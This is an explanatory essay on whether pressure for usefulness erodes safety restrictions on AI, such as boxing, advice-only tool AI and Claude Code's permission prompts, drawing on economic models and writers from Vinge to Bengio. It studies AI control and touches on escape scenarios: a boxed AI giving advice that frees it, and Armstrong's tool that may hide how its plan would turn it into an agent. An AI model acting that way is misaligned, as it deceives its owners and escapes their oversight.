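# The argument that usefulness pressure defeats every restriction on AI systems

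## What does the claim say, and who has made it?

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a limit on an AI system will not last if it makes the system less useful. Even if a developer or a government imposes the limit for good safety reasons, they argue, someone will eventually lift it because an unlimited system is faster, earns more, or can do more. The standard examples are AI that only gives advice, whose owners will want it to act, and AI kept off the internet, whose owners will want to connect it.

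Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, came with a limit of this kind. It edits files and runs commands on the user's own computer, and a wrong command can delete a database or publish private code. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes default settings that required the assistant to ask the user before writing any file or running any command. The user therefore had to stay nearby, and could not "kick off a large task and walk away".

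Anthropic reported figures on this burden in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The prompts asked developers for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Users approved 97% of them, so the prompts rarely changed what the assistant did. Business customers who let an automated check decide for them shipped about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review). Anthropic sells the product, and these customers chose to switch, so some of the difference may reflect which customers switched rather than the effect of the prompts.

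### The terms

A *restriction* is any limit, set by the developer, the user or the law, on what an AI system can do or reach, or on what people may use it for. Its *usefulness loss* is the reduction it causes in speed, quality, revenue or range of tasks. The Claude Code prompts reduce speed because the assistant waits for an answer, and they reduce range because nobody can leave it to work overnight. A restriction can cause a large usefulness loss and still be well worth having. Other restrictions cause almost none. For example, few customers would pay extra for a coding assistant that could delete their backups. *Usefulness pressure* is the incentive this loss creates to remove the restriction.

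People *abandon* a restriction when they remove it, or keep it in name only, without replacing it. *Substitution* is replacing it with a less burdensome restriction meant to guard against the same harm.

This literature often discusses two restrictions. *Boxing* means isolating an AI system from the outside world, especially the internet. The other is to build only *tool AI*, systems that give information or advice and leave every action to a person. An *agent* takes a series of actions itself, towards a goal somebody gave it. A route planner is a tool, while a self-driving car is an agent. Claude Code with its permission prompts switched on falls between the two, because it works out the steps and carries them out, but a person has to approve each one.

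### Where the argument came from

Both proposals concerned AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge credited an early form of boxing to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine the machines' results and use them safely.

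Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought neither physical barriers nor built-in rules would work. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers' would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than those without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous models. He also thought legal bans would fail, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

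The objection to barriers is about what the machine does, and the objection to rules is about what people do. Only the latter is an argument from usefulness pressure. It is worth keeping them apart, because a box that no AI could ever break out of would still be a box that its owner might open. (There is also an argument, in *Tools want to become agents*, that a tool asked for the best plan may well recommend using itself as an agent. That is a point about the advice, and again not about the owner's incentives.)

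The more tightly an AI system is boxed, the less useful it is, and a perfectly leakproof box would leave it with no use at all. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field's proposals, point out that such a box would prevent people from even observing the system inside. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who noted that an AI of any use or interest "must have some effects on us". Less complete restrictions also limit usefulness. A system that did not know human beings existed would be less likely to try manipulating them, but it would also be fit for fewer tasks.

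A looser proposal was the oracle, an artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system at or above human level across a wide variety of domains), that only answers questions. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came to a similar idea while assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to make advanced AI "friendly" by design. He debated it in a phone call and then a month of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, who took the institute's side (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car.

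Karnofsky developed the idea in a critique of the institute in May 2012, part of which circulated as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. As he described them, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating, from a given set of data, which action would do most to maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, for a person to use or discard. Programmers can choose which second step to write wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought they could do this in most or all modern software. He distinguished his tool, which had no goals, from an oracle, which he took to be a system with its own goals that people hoped to keep contained. Both leave the acting to a person, though, so the argument from usefulness applies to both. An AGI run as a tool, he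 wrote, could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one run as an agent.

Tallinn had already given the reply a year earlier, in the emails. He argued that very little separates the two designs, because somebody need only add a short "master" program that asks the tool for the best action, carries it out, and asks again. He also suggested that if several groups each had such a system, they would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make theirs the most powerful, and one way to do that is to cut the time it spends waiting for a human.

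Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but did not think it mattered much. He answered that the first reckless person to switch on such a system would probably win outright before a race between several of them could develop, and that even a greedy owner would be wary of letting it act by itself. In 2012 he added that if people were going to release agents in a race for power, the remedy was security measures to stop them. He also expected his own restriction to loosen somewhat. People could let a tool skip particular steps of human review when it gathered data, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

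### Three statements of different strength

Later writers have made the same reply with very different degrees of confidence. Sotala and Yampolskiy are the most careful. They observe that a free-acting AGI could serve its creators better than a constrained one, and that this "reduces the probability" that people will adopt external constraints universally. They do not say by how much, and most developers might still box their systems even if it is less likely that *every* developer will.

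They make a stronger claim about oracles, which they judge "unlikely to remain as pure oracles for long". Their main example is high-frequency trading, where programs make decisions within fractions of a second, too quickly to consult anybody. They expect the same in any broad field that combines high stakes, opponents and a need for speed. But they consider this outcome likely, not certain, and still list both boxes and oracles among the more promising medium-term measures. They tentatively suggest developing ready-made confinement software that is "easy and cheap to use", because a project is more likely to take a precaution that is easy to deploy. That advice only makes sense if the burden of a precaution affects whether people adopt it.

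The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both commercially and in intelligence. Gwern grants that obstacles such as legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

The word "stop" makes this a modest claim. A law could keep agents out of some line of work for good, and the sentence would still be true as long as people in that work stood to gain from using them. Gwern goes further in the next sentence, predicting that people will systematically prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse, and earlier in the essay describes the Pentagon as "inevitably" sliding towards fully autonomous drone warfare. A reader can therefore take either the modest claim or the bolder one from the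 essay.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, make the claim boldly in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but barriers "only delay the inevitable". They write that agents that fully replace human labour "will inevitably be created" because such agents will provide immense utility that tools cannot.

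Barnett and colleagues limit even this claim to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. They accept that a technology is easy to hold back when a substitute works nearly as well for nearly the same price, and they support this distinction with historical cases, from the printing press to nuclear weapons. They also accept that societies may manage to delay an overwhelmingly advantageous technology or regulate its use, but they think going without it altogether is impossible. Their claim is about whether full agents will come to exist, and it would still be true if every one of them operated under heavy restrictions.

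Barnett and colleagues conclude that "We should be glad", citing the prospect of medical cures and great material abundance. The only real choice they see is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about. Most of the other people who make the argument dread where it leads. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible results, and Sotala and Yampolskiy were writing about catastrophe. A more recent example is *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The page says simply that AI companies are trying to build agents because "it makes business sense" and users want them. Someone who fears advanced AI can take the argument as a reason not to rely heavily on confining AI systems or limiting them to being tools, whereas Barnett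 and colleagues take it as a reason not to hold back.

### Three versions of the claim

These statements suggest three different claims. Each claim, as worded below, is broader than the original statement because it covers all kinds of restrictions, not just boxing or the choice between tools and agents.

- The statistical version: the higher a restriction's usefulness cost, the more often or the sooner people abandon it.
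- The tendency version: for as long as a restriction has a usefulness cost, that cost gives somebody an incentive to remove it, whether or not the restriction ever falls.
- The universal version: people will eventually abandon every restriction that has a usefulness cost.

The statistical version adapts a claim by Sotala and Yampolskiy. They wrote about whether people would adopt restrictions in the first place, which is slightly different from whether people would drop restrictions they had already adopted. The tendency version is close to Gwern's own words. The universal version goes further than Barnett and colleagues do, since it drops their exceptions and turns a claim about what people will build into one about every limit they might place on it. Still, someone has to believe the universal version to dismiss a proposed restriction solely because it makes the system less useful.

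None of the three versions follows from either of the others. The tendency version could be true even if no restriction ever fell, because an incentive can exist without anyone acting on it successfully. Reaching the universal version from there requires the further premise that the pressure eventually succeeds. The statistical version could be true while most restrictions survived, provided that those that reduce usefulness more fell more often than those that reduce it less. It could also be false even if every restriction fell, if both kinds fell equally fast. A single restriction that reduced usefulness and lasted permanently would refute the universal version, but "eventually" sets no deadline, which is one reason for the charge that no observation could count against it.

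The versions have different implications for Claude Code's permission prompts. The tendency version holds if some developers lose time to the prompts and want them removed. If the statistical version is right, a prompt before every command should tend to disappear sooner than one that appears only when the assistant is about to wipe a company's live database, because the rarer prompt interrupts far less work. The universal version implies that both prompts will disappear and nothing will replace them. If an automated check replaced the human one and was meant to catch the same dangerous commands, that would be a substitution, so it would not count as an instance of the universal version.

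## How would usefulness bring a restriction down?

Getting from an incentive to remove a restriction to its actual removal takes several premises:

1. The restriction has a usefulness cost.
2. Somebody who is able to remove the restriction would gain by doing so.
3. That gain is larger than what the removal would cost the same person or organisation.
4. Nothing else stops them.
5. So they remove it.

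The conclusion follows if people act on their interests, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Premise 2 adds to premise 1 because the people who suffer from a restriction often can't lift it. If a hospital requires a doctor to confirm every diagnosis an AI system makes, patients wait longer, but they don't write the hospital's rules. Premise 4 covers obstacles that prevent people from removing a restriction at all, such as an engineer who refuses to write the code. Fines belong under premise 3, since a company can decide to pay them.

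The tendency version requires only premises 1 and 2, while the universal version requires all four to eventually hold for every restriction that makes a system less useful. Most of the difficulty is in premise 3, which compares two amounts that vary between actors.

### The decision rule for one actor

For a single actor the comparison is: remove the restriction when

*G* > *P* + *A* + *R*

*G* is the gain this actor gets. *P* is the penalties it expects, *A* is the accident losses it expects, and *R* is the business and trust it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. *P*, *A* and *R* are each the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

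Suppose a company sells AI bookkeeping software that asks the client to approve every payment. Dropping the approval step would bring in $10 million a year. It would also create a 2% yearly chance of an error costing the company $250 million in refunds, fines and lost customers. That is an expected cost of $5 million a year, so the company drops the step. If it estimated the chance at 5%, the expected cost would be $12.5 million and it would keep the step, even though the step would be just as much of a nuisance.

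A restriction can fall because someone comes to think the danger is smaller. Sotala's 2016 essay *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* gives several reasons why people might voluntarily release a confined AI. One is that its makers may believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is safe. Another is desperation, since someone who is dying or losing a war may have so little left to lose that the possible harm hardly matters to them. People might also free an AI because they think confining it is wrong, but that reason has nothing to do with usefulness.

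The rule counts only the part of the benefit to society that the actor can capture, and that part may be small. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. At that rate, if lifting a restriction were worth $1 billion to the public, the company that lifted it would gain $22 million, and an expected accident loss of $30 million would keep the restriction in place. The 2.2% is an average over American business outside farming, and an AI company with a popular subscription might keep far more. Still, a restriction can survive when society would gain from its removal but nobody who could lift it would gain enough.

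The rule can also favour removing a restriction when society would be worse off without it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If an AI system makes it possible to create fake sexual images of real people, the harm falls on those people rather than on the developer. Bengio and colleagues are also unsure whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders and users. In a company's calculation, that uncertainty makes *P* smaller or at least harder to estimate.

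An actor may also gain only what a rival loses, in which case society gains nothing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines this kind of gain with a shared danger in an economic model of competing AI laboratories. A laboratory that speeds up its research improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, and it counts only its own share of the added risk of catastrophe. In the paper's main example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months.

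Gan attributes most of the pressure to the contest for the prize, but this result deserves some caution because he assumed the racing speed and then set the strength of the contest to produce it. The model is also about the pace of research, which is not quite a restriction on what an AI system may do. But a company deciding whether to drop a safety limit faces the same kind of calculation.

### Four routes

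**The user switches the restriction off.** A developer ships a product with a restriction and a setting that turns it off, perhaps because some customers have good reasons to use the setting. The restriction delays the user a little every day, while the accident it guards against is rare. After some weeks without an accident, the user decides that the danger was exaggerated and changes the setting. Some of the possible losses are the user's own, such as deleted files, but others fall on people who had no say, such as a client whose records leak. The developer can prevent this by removing the setting, but then has to worry about customers who wanted it.

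**The developer drops the restriction to win customers.** Buyers choose the product that interrupts them less, and the developer of the other product loosens its restriction to win them back. Bengio and colleagues say that firms investing heavily in risk mitigation "may face competitive disadvantages", for example when they delay a release for more testing and lose market share to less cautious competitors. They see a similar trade-off between countries. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited.

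But competitors do not always have to race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two profit-maximising firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause, and that see each other's progress. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, and either racing or restraint can happen when it is moderate. When the risk is high, restraint is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can then build a larger lead before the other responds. This suggests that a limit should last longer if rivals can check that it is being followed.

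*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result for a race to deploy artificial general intelligence first. When the winner keeps the gains but the whole world shares the harm from a catastrophe, greater danger widens the gap between when competitors deploy and when deployment would be best for society, rather than making them careful. Both papers are theoretical, and neither settles how real companies behave. Together they show that competition alone is not enough to establish premise 3, because the outcome also depends on how much of the disaster a firm expects to suffer and whether its rivals can respond in time.

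**A less cautious newcomer takes the market.** Sotala accepts that the danger of a malfunction might stop major, established companies from handing control to AI, but he thinks the same danger gives startups an opening. Unlike an established company, a startup has little reputation or business to lose. A firm worth $5 million cannot pay for a $500 million accident, whatever a court orders. The startup offers the unrestricted system, customers move to it, and the established company must either follow or shrink. If it shrinks, most of the market ends up using unrestricted systems even though no company has removed a restriction.

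Sotala cites algorithmic trading, in which firms trust software with enormous sums, as evidence that some companies will take such risks. His example is Knight Capital, an American firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software fault. The SEC (2013), the US stock-market regulator, later put the loss at more than $460 million. New code had triggered a defective old function in the firm's order-sending system, and the system could no longer register when an order had been filled. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 from customers.

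Knight risked its own money as well as other people's. Its trading loss was nearly forty times the $12 million fine and pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A rule the regulator had adopted in 2010 already required risk controls. Yet the firm's controls could not stop the orders, and nobody acted on 97 automated emails, sent before the market opened, that pointed to an error.

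The Knight case supports the argument less than it seems to. The SEC describes inadequate controls and poor testing, but does not say that Knight considered a safeguard and rejected it for the sake of speed. The case does show that a firm can badly neglect the risk of a loss it would bear itself. The decision rule depends on the losses an actor expects, and the actor can misjudge them.

**The restriction stays in the rules, but people stop applying it.** A person must still approve what the system recommends, but stops reading it. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of APACHE, a computer program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust such a program, acting on its recommendations may become routine and challenging them difficult. Eventually the program may in effect dictate clinical decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that this could happen, but they don't cite a hospital where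 it had.

Doctors still have an incentive to defer to the program. Reading carefully takes time, and a doctor who overrules the program and turns out to be wrong has to answer for it alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy make the same point about bureaucrats, who often follow procedure to the letter because it protects them from blame, and who would be even safer obeying an AI system. So ignoring the restriction may reduce *R* for the person doing the work, and the restriction can lapse without any manager deciding to abandon it.

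Sotala and Yampolskiy's military examples involve both open and silent loosening. The American military was seeking to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can intervene. That is an open change of policy, and it counts as a substitution if the supervisor can actually stop the weapon. But with some systems for shooting down incoming missiles, the operator has only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala remarks that this may be too short for a meaningful decision, and if so, the supervisor doesn't really restrict the system. Sotala and Yampolskiy also mention robots that point out snipers to soldiers. If the soldiers just shoot where the robot points, giving the robot its own gun would remove very little human control.

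### One developer, or all of them?

Each route removes a restriction somewhere. The claim that the restriction will disappear everywhere is much stronger, and simple arithmetic shows how much stronger.

Suppose ten developers all maintain the same limit, and each has a 5% chance per year of dropping it permanently, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep it for ten years is 0.95^(10 × 10), or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one drops it is about 99.4%.

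The chance that a particular developer has dropped the limit is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The chance that all ten have dropped it is (1 − 0.95^10)^10, or about one in nine thousand. On average, about six of the ten will still have the limit.

The universal version becomes more likely over longer periods. The chance that all ten restrictions have given way is about 45% after fifty years and about 94% after a century. But these figures assume that the 5% chance never shrinks, whatever laws or habits develop in the meantime.

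The first developer to drop a restriction need not be greedy. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts only on their own judgment, somebody takes the step more often than is best. With ten developers, a restriction can fall because the most optimistic one wrongly judges that dropping it would do good.

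How much one defection matters depends on the danger. If a single unrestricted system could cause a catastrophe, the pessimist's argument requires only one developer to defect, and the restraint of the six careful developers does not remove the danger. If the harm grows with the number of unrestricted systems in use, as it would with bad medical advice, the six careful developers prevent much of it. Claims that customers will have no restricted product left to choose, or that holding out is pointless for any company, depend on nearly all developers defecting.

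*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes races in which any competitor might cause a disaster from races in which only the winner can. Suppose nine careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and one reckless developer has a 50% chance (the numbers are invented). If any of them can cause it, the total risk is about 54%. If only the winner can, and all ten are equally likely to win, the risk is about 6%. The second risk rises to about 25% if recklessness makes the tenth developer fast enough to win half the time.

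Competition also undermines the assumption that the ten decide independently. Once one developer has dropped the limit, the rest may start losing customers, and whether all ten eventually drop it depends heavily on how strongly they respond. Suppose that from the following year each remaining developer has a 30% yearly chance of dropping the limit, instead of 5%. The chance that at least one developer drops it within ten years is still 99.4%, but the chance that all ten do rises from 0.01% to about 53%.

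A little experimental evidence supports this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people in a two-player race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more at once, but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it when they were behind, though this result was less robust and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses.

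The researchers had not planned to test either pattern, and the hypotheses they had planned to test were not supported. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and neither did people's general attitude to risk. People playing a short game are also very different from a company with lawyers and a board. But the finding about opponents is what one would expect if defections spread.

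One company's defection could also discourage others. If the first company to drop a limit suffers a public disaster, the others may become more committed to keeping it, or a government may forbid them to follow. An agreement could discourage defections too, provided it changes what each company stands to gain or lose. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. He accepts that audits could reduce risk, but doesn't expect the accord to slow development, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. In his model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

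### Restrictions that customers want

Some limits make a product better, which counts against premise 1. A company that buys an AI system to answer its customers does not want it to insult them or invent refund policies. A developer that removed the safeguards against this would lose sales, so usefulness pressure would favour keeping the safeguards.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers reputational damage or penalties. Each agency can spend money on further safety training to make such errors rarer. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Competition therefore strengthens this safeguard in the model, and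 firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole.

Under the same decision rule, the provider may spend too little on making the model safer, because the agencies get much of the benefit and their fees do not fully repay the provider.

Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. He also assumes that extra safety investment costs money but does not make the model less useful. His result therefore shows that many safeguards never come under usefulness pressure, not that restrictions can withstand it. These safeguards are likely to be the ones against frequent, visible errors that annoy paying customers. Customers have no such annoyance to make them demand safeguards against rare disasters that would mostly hurt strangers.

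## Must an AI that only advises lose to one that acts?

The most developed argument that usefulness defeats restrictions concerns only one of them, the rule that an AI system may advise but not act. Gwern's first objection to this rule is economic, since people want things done and having a person approve every action slows the work. Gwern also thinks a system that can choose its own actions will learn and reason better, so even a customer who wanted only advice would get better advice from an agent.

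### The reviewer as a bottleneck

Few people want advice for its own sake. A driver who looks up a route wants to arrive, and someone who asks which stock to hold for the next few microseconds wants to profit. The advice is useless to them until a person acts on it, and by then it may be too late.

Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show how much the person slows things down. Under this law, removing a step that takes a fraction *p* of the total time makes the whole process 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast.

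The incentive to remove human review grows as an AI system gets faster, even if the review takes no longer than before. Suppose a system takes 54 minutes to prepare an insurance claim and a person takes 6 minutes to review it. Removing the review makes the job 1.11 times as fast. If a better system prepares the same claim in 6 minutes, removing the review cuts the job from 12 minutes to 6, which doubles the speed. If the system needed only one minute, removing the review would make the job seven times as fast.

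The company also has to count the errors that the reviewer catches. Say it earns $100 for each claim, always has another claim waiting, and would lose an average of *L* dollars per claim to those errors if nobody reviewed them. With the slower system, it earns $100 an hour with reviews and 1.11 × ($100 − *L*) without them, so dropping the review pays only if *L* is below $10. With the 6-minute system, it earns $500 an hour with reviews and 10 × ($100 − *L*) without them, and the threshold rises to $50. (Saving the reviewer's wage would raise both thresholds somewhat.)

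The threshold is *p* times what the claim earns, and *p* stays below 1 however fast the system gets, so the threshold never reaches $100. If one unreviewed claim in a thousand led to a $200,000 loss, *L* would be $200 and the company would keep the review at any speed. But a better system may also make fewer errors, which would lower *L* as the threshold rises.

Amdahl's law assumes that the system sits idle while the person reads. In a claims office, the system could start on the next claim, and the company could hire a second reviewer. Review would then cost wages and delay each claim a little, but the office would finish as many claims as it would without review. Waiting is harder to avoid when each decision depends on the result of the last one, as in high-frequency trading. Gwern points out that if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program can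 never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

A reviewer may eventually make the results worse, too. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people, not necessarily grandmasters, picked among the suggested moves. From around 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, including slips of the mouse. Gwern also doubts that pilots make airliners safer on balance, since most accidents now involve human error. But airlines still carry pilots, so doubts about a reviewer's value are evidently not enough to remove the reviewer.

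### Acting as a way of learning

Gwern considers the argument about intelligence the more important one. It rests on a broad definition of action that includes choices a system makes inside its own computation. For example, an image-recognition system can choose which part of a picture to examine closely and how long to work on a difficult picture. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from. It can also look things up on the internet, adjust its own design, or run experiments.

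Choosing what to look at can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a potter wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, above which a glaze cracks. If she tests temperatures at random, she will need something like a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree. If she tests 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, she will need ten. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which the number of examples required falls from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the remaining error.

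Acting can also produce examples that nobody has recorded. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned by predicting the moves in human games. According to Gwern, that brought it to the level of a professional, and it then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in the human games. Programs that learn only from human games can have serious trouble with strategies so bad that no human would try them, because they have never seen a response to one.

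Gwern admits that these methods are harder to build, can take far more computation to train, and sometimes use data less efficiently. But he claims that they perform better in the end, and that their lead probably grows as computers and datasets get bigger.

Much of this is compatible with a system that only advises. A Go program that trained by playing itself can display its best move and leave a person to play it. YouTube, another of Gwern's examples, replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards through trial and error. Its lead developer called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system factored in how its suggestions affected users later on, but it still only suggested videos.

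So the argument is mainly about how developers train a system, and it may not defeat a limit on what the system can do afterwards. Some of Gwern's cases need access to the outside world, such as searching the internet or running physical experiments. A developer could allow those and still forbid the system from spending money. The argument is a bigger problem for Karnofsky, who thought his tool would be safe because it had no goals. A system trained to win rewards may acquire goals, even if a person carries out everything it recommends.

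### The superset proof

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can choose to only give advice when acting wouldn't help, so it does at least as well as the tool, and it does better when acting helps.

In symbols, let *T* be the set of strategies open to a tool, *W* the wider set open to an agent, and *V*(*s*) the value of following strategy *s*. Every strategy in *T* is also in *W*, so

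max{*V*(*s*) : *s* in *W*} ≥ max{*V*(*s*) : *s* in *T*}.

The inequality is correct, but it allows a tie. Gwern acknowledges that a reader could accept it and still believe that tools and agents will be equally intelligent. The inequality also compares the best strategy in each set, and a real system has to find that strategy. Gwern therefore adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and, where acting does help, a long enough future for the benefits to outweigh the losses from trying things out.

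The proviso is hard to meet when errors are rare and expensive. Suppose a firm earns $100 each time it uses a system's advice. If it lets the system act, it earns $110 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses $2,000 in the other one. Acting is then worth about $89 on average, so the firm should stick to advice. But there is a 60% chance that nothing goes wrong the first fifty times the system acts, and until the firm suffers a $2,000 loss, all its experience favours letting the system act.

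Even an agent that knew exactly when to hold back could cost more than a tool. The proof leaves out this extra cost because *V* depends only on the strategy the system follows, so an ability it never uses doesn't lower *V*. But a fraudster can trick a system that holds a company's bank password into paying a false invoice, whereas a system without the password can at worst recommend paying it. The company has to monitor the first system, insure it, and perhaps answer in court for what it does. If this costs an extra $50,000 a year, the agent is the better purchase only for jobs where its ability to act adds more than $50,000 a year to the value of its work.

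### A tool that recommends itself

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a tool asked to find the best realistic plan for some goal, using whatever resources its owner has. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing the owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it, even without pressure from competitors or impatient customers. The smarter the tool, the better this plan becomes. The plan need not say this explicitly, and might instead involve copying the software into a new design, or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

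In the discussion under the essay, one reader objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent that carried on forever. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't restrict what the plan contains. The reader was unconvinced and said that Google Maps doesn't give you a route to Timbuktu when you ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. The discussion did not settle how far a toy example like this applies to real systems.

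An owner who understands such a plan can weigh its gains and losses as they would a consultant's proposal, and still turn it down. But Armstrong thinks the tool might hide what the plan would do, depending on how its makers had programmed its preferences. The owner could then give up the restriction without knowing it.

### Can one system think and another act?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has replied to Gwern that he expects tools and agents to specialise. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he doesn't insist on keeping a human in the loop. But he thinks it is hard to find a better way of turning computing power into intelligence than training a model to make predictions on a fixed body of data. For example, he estimates that 99.9% of the computation used to build GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, went into training it to predict text. A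 light addition then turned it into something people could talk to. An agent could likewise be a thin layer over a very large model that never acts.

If Barak is right that little of the intelligence comes from acting, the argument about intelligence is much weaker. But the economic argument is stronger, because a thin layer takes little work to add, as Tallinn had told Karnofsky when describing his short "master" program. Barak's example is also several generations old. In April 2026, Rob Wiblin, interviewing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, described "an enormous amount of effort" going into making models proactive agents.

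Bengio, who won the Turing Award for computer science in 2018, had proposed an alternative with Cohen and other colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Its training would distinguish "somebody said X" from "X is true". If many people in its training data said the Earth was flat, it would try to explain why they said so. Researchers could use it to speed up science or to help build smarter AI safely. It could also check the actions that other companies' agents proposed and block the dangerous ones.

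The proposal conceded a good deal to the argument from usefulness. Bengio and colleagues wrote that competition between companies and between countries was selecting for more autonomous AI, and that the only solution was global coordination. They hoped that a safe way of getting many of AI's benefits would make coordination easier. They also admitted that somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by using a loop much like Tallinn's. They looked to security measures, technical safeguards and the law to prevent this.

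Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing the idea. Its plans have moved towards agents. He told Wiblin that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents", and that the next step after the guardrail was an agentic Scientist AI. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal, and choose on that basis. The predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answers were, so that the system could reject questions it couldn't answer reliably.

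In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case for the predictor. It argues that because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, the predictor is extremely unlikely, under stated assumptions, to develop hidden goals. The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's current work includes those agents.

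Money is another difficulty. Wiblin wrote that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and that a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money would go towards an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada. Governments can evidently fund a design like this without waiting for customers, though so far they have not matched its competitors' funding.

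Bengio's change of plan fits the tendency version of the claim. He set out to offer an alternative to agents, and the demand for agents has shaped what he intends to build next. But LawZero has not abandoned the predictor, and its research page still describes the Scientist AI as a source of guardrails and oversight for agents. The new design drops the rule against acting and checks each action instead. If the mathematical guarantees carry over to agents, as Bengio believes they will, then one restriction has replaced another.

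### How much is acting worth?

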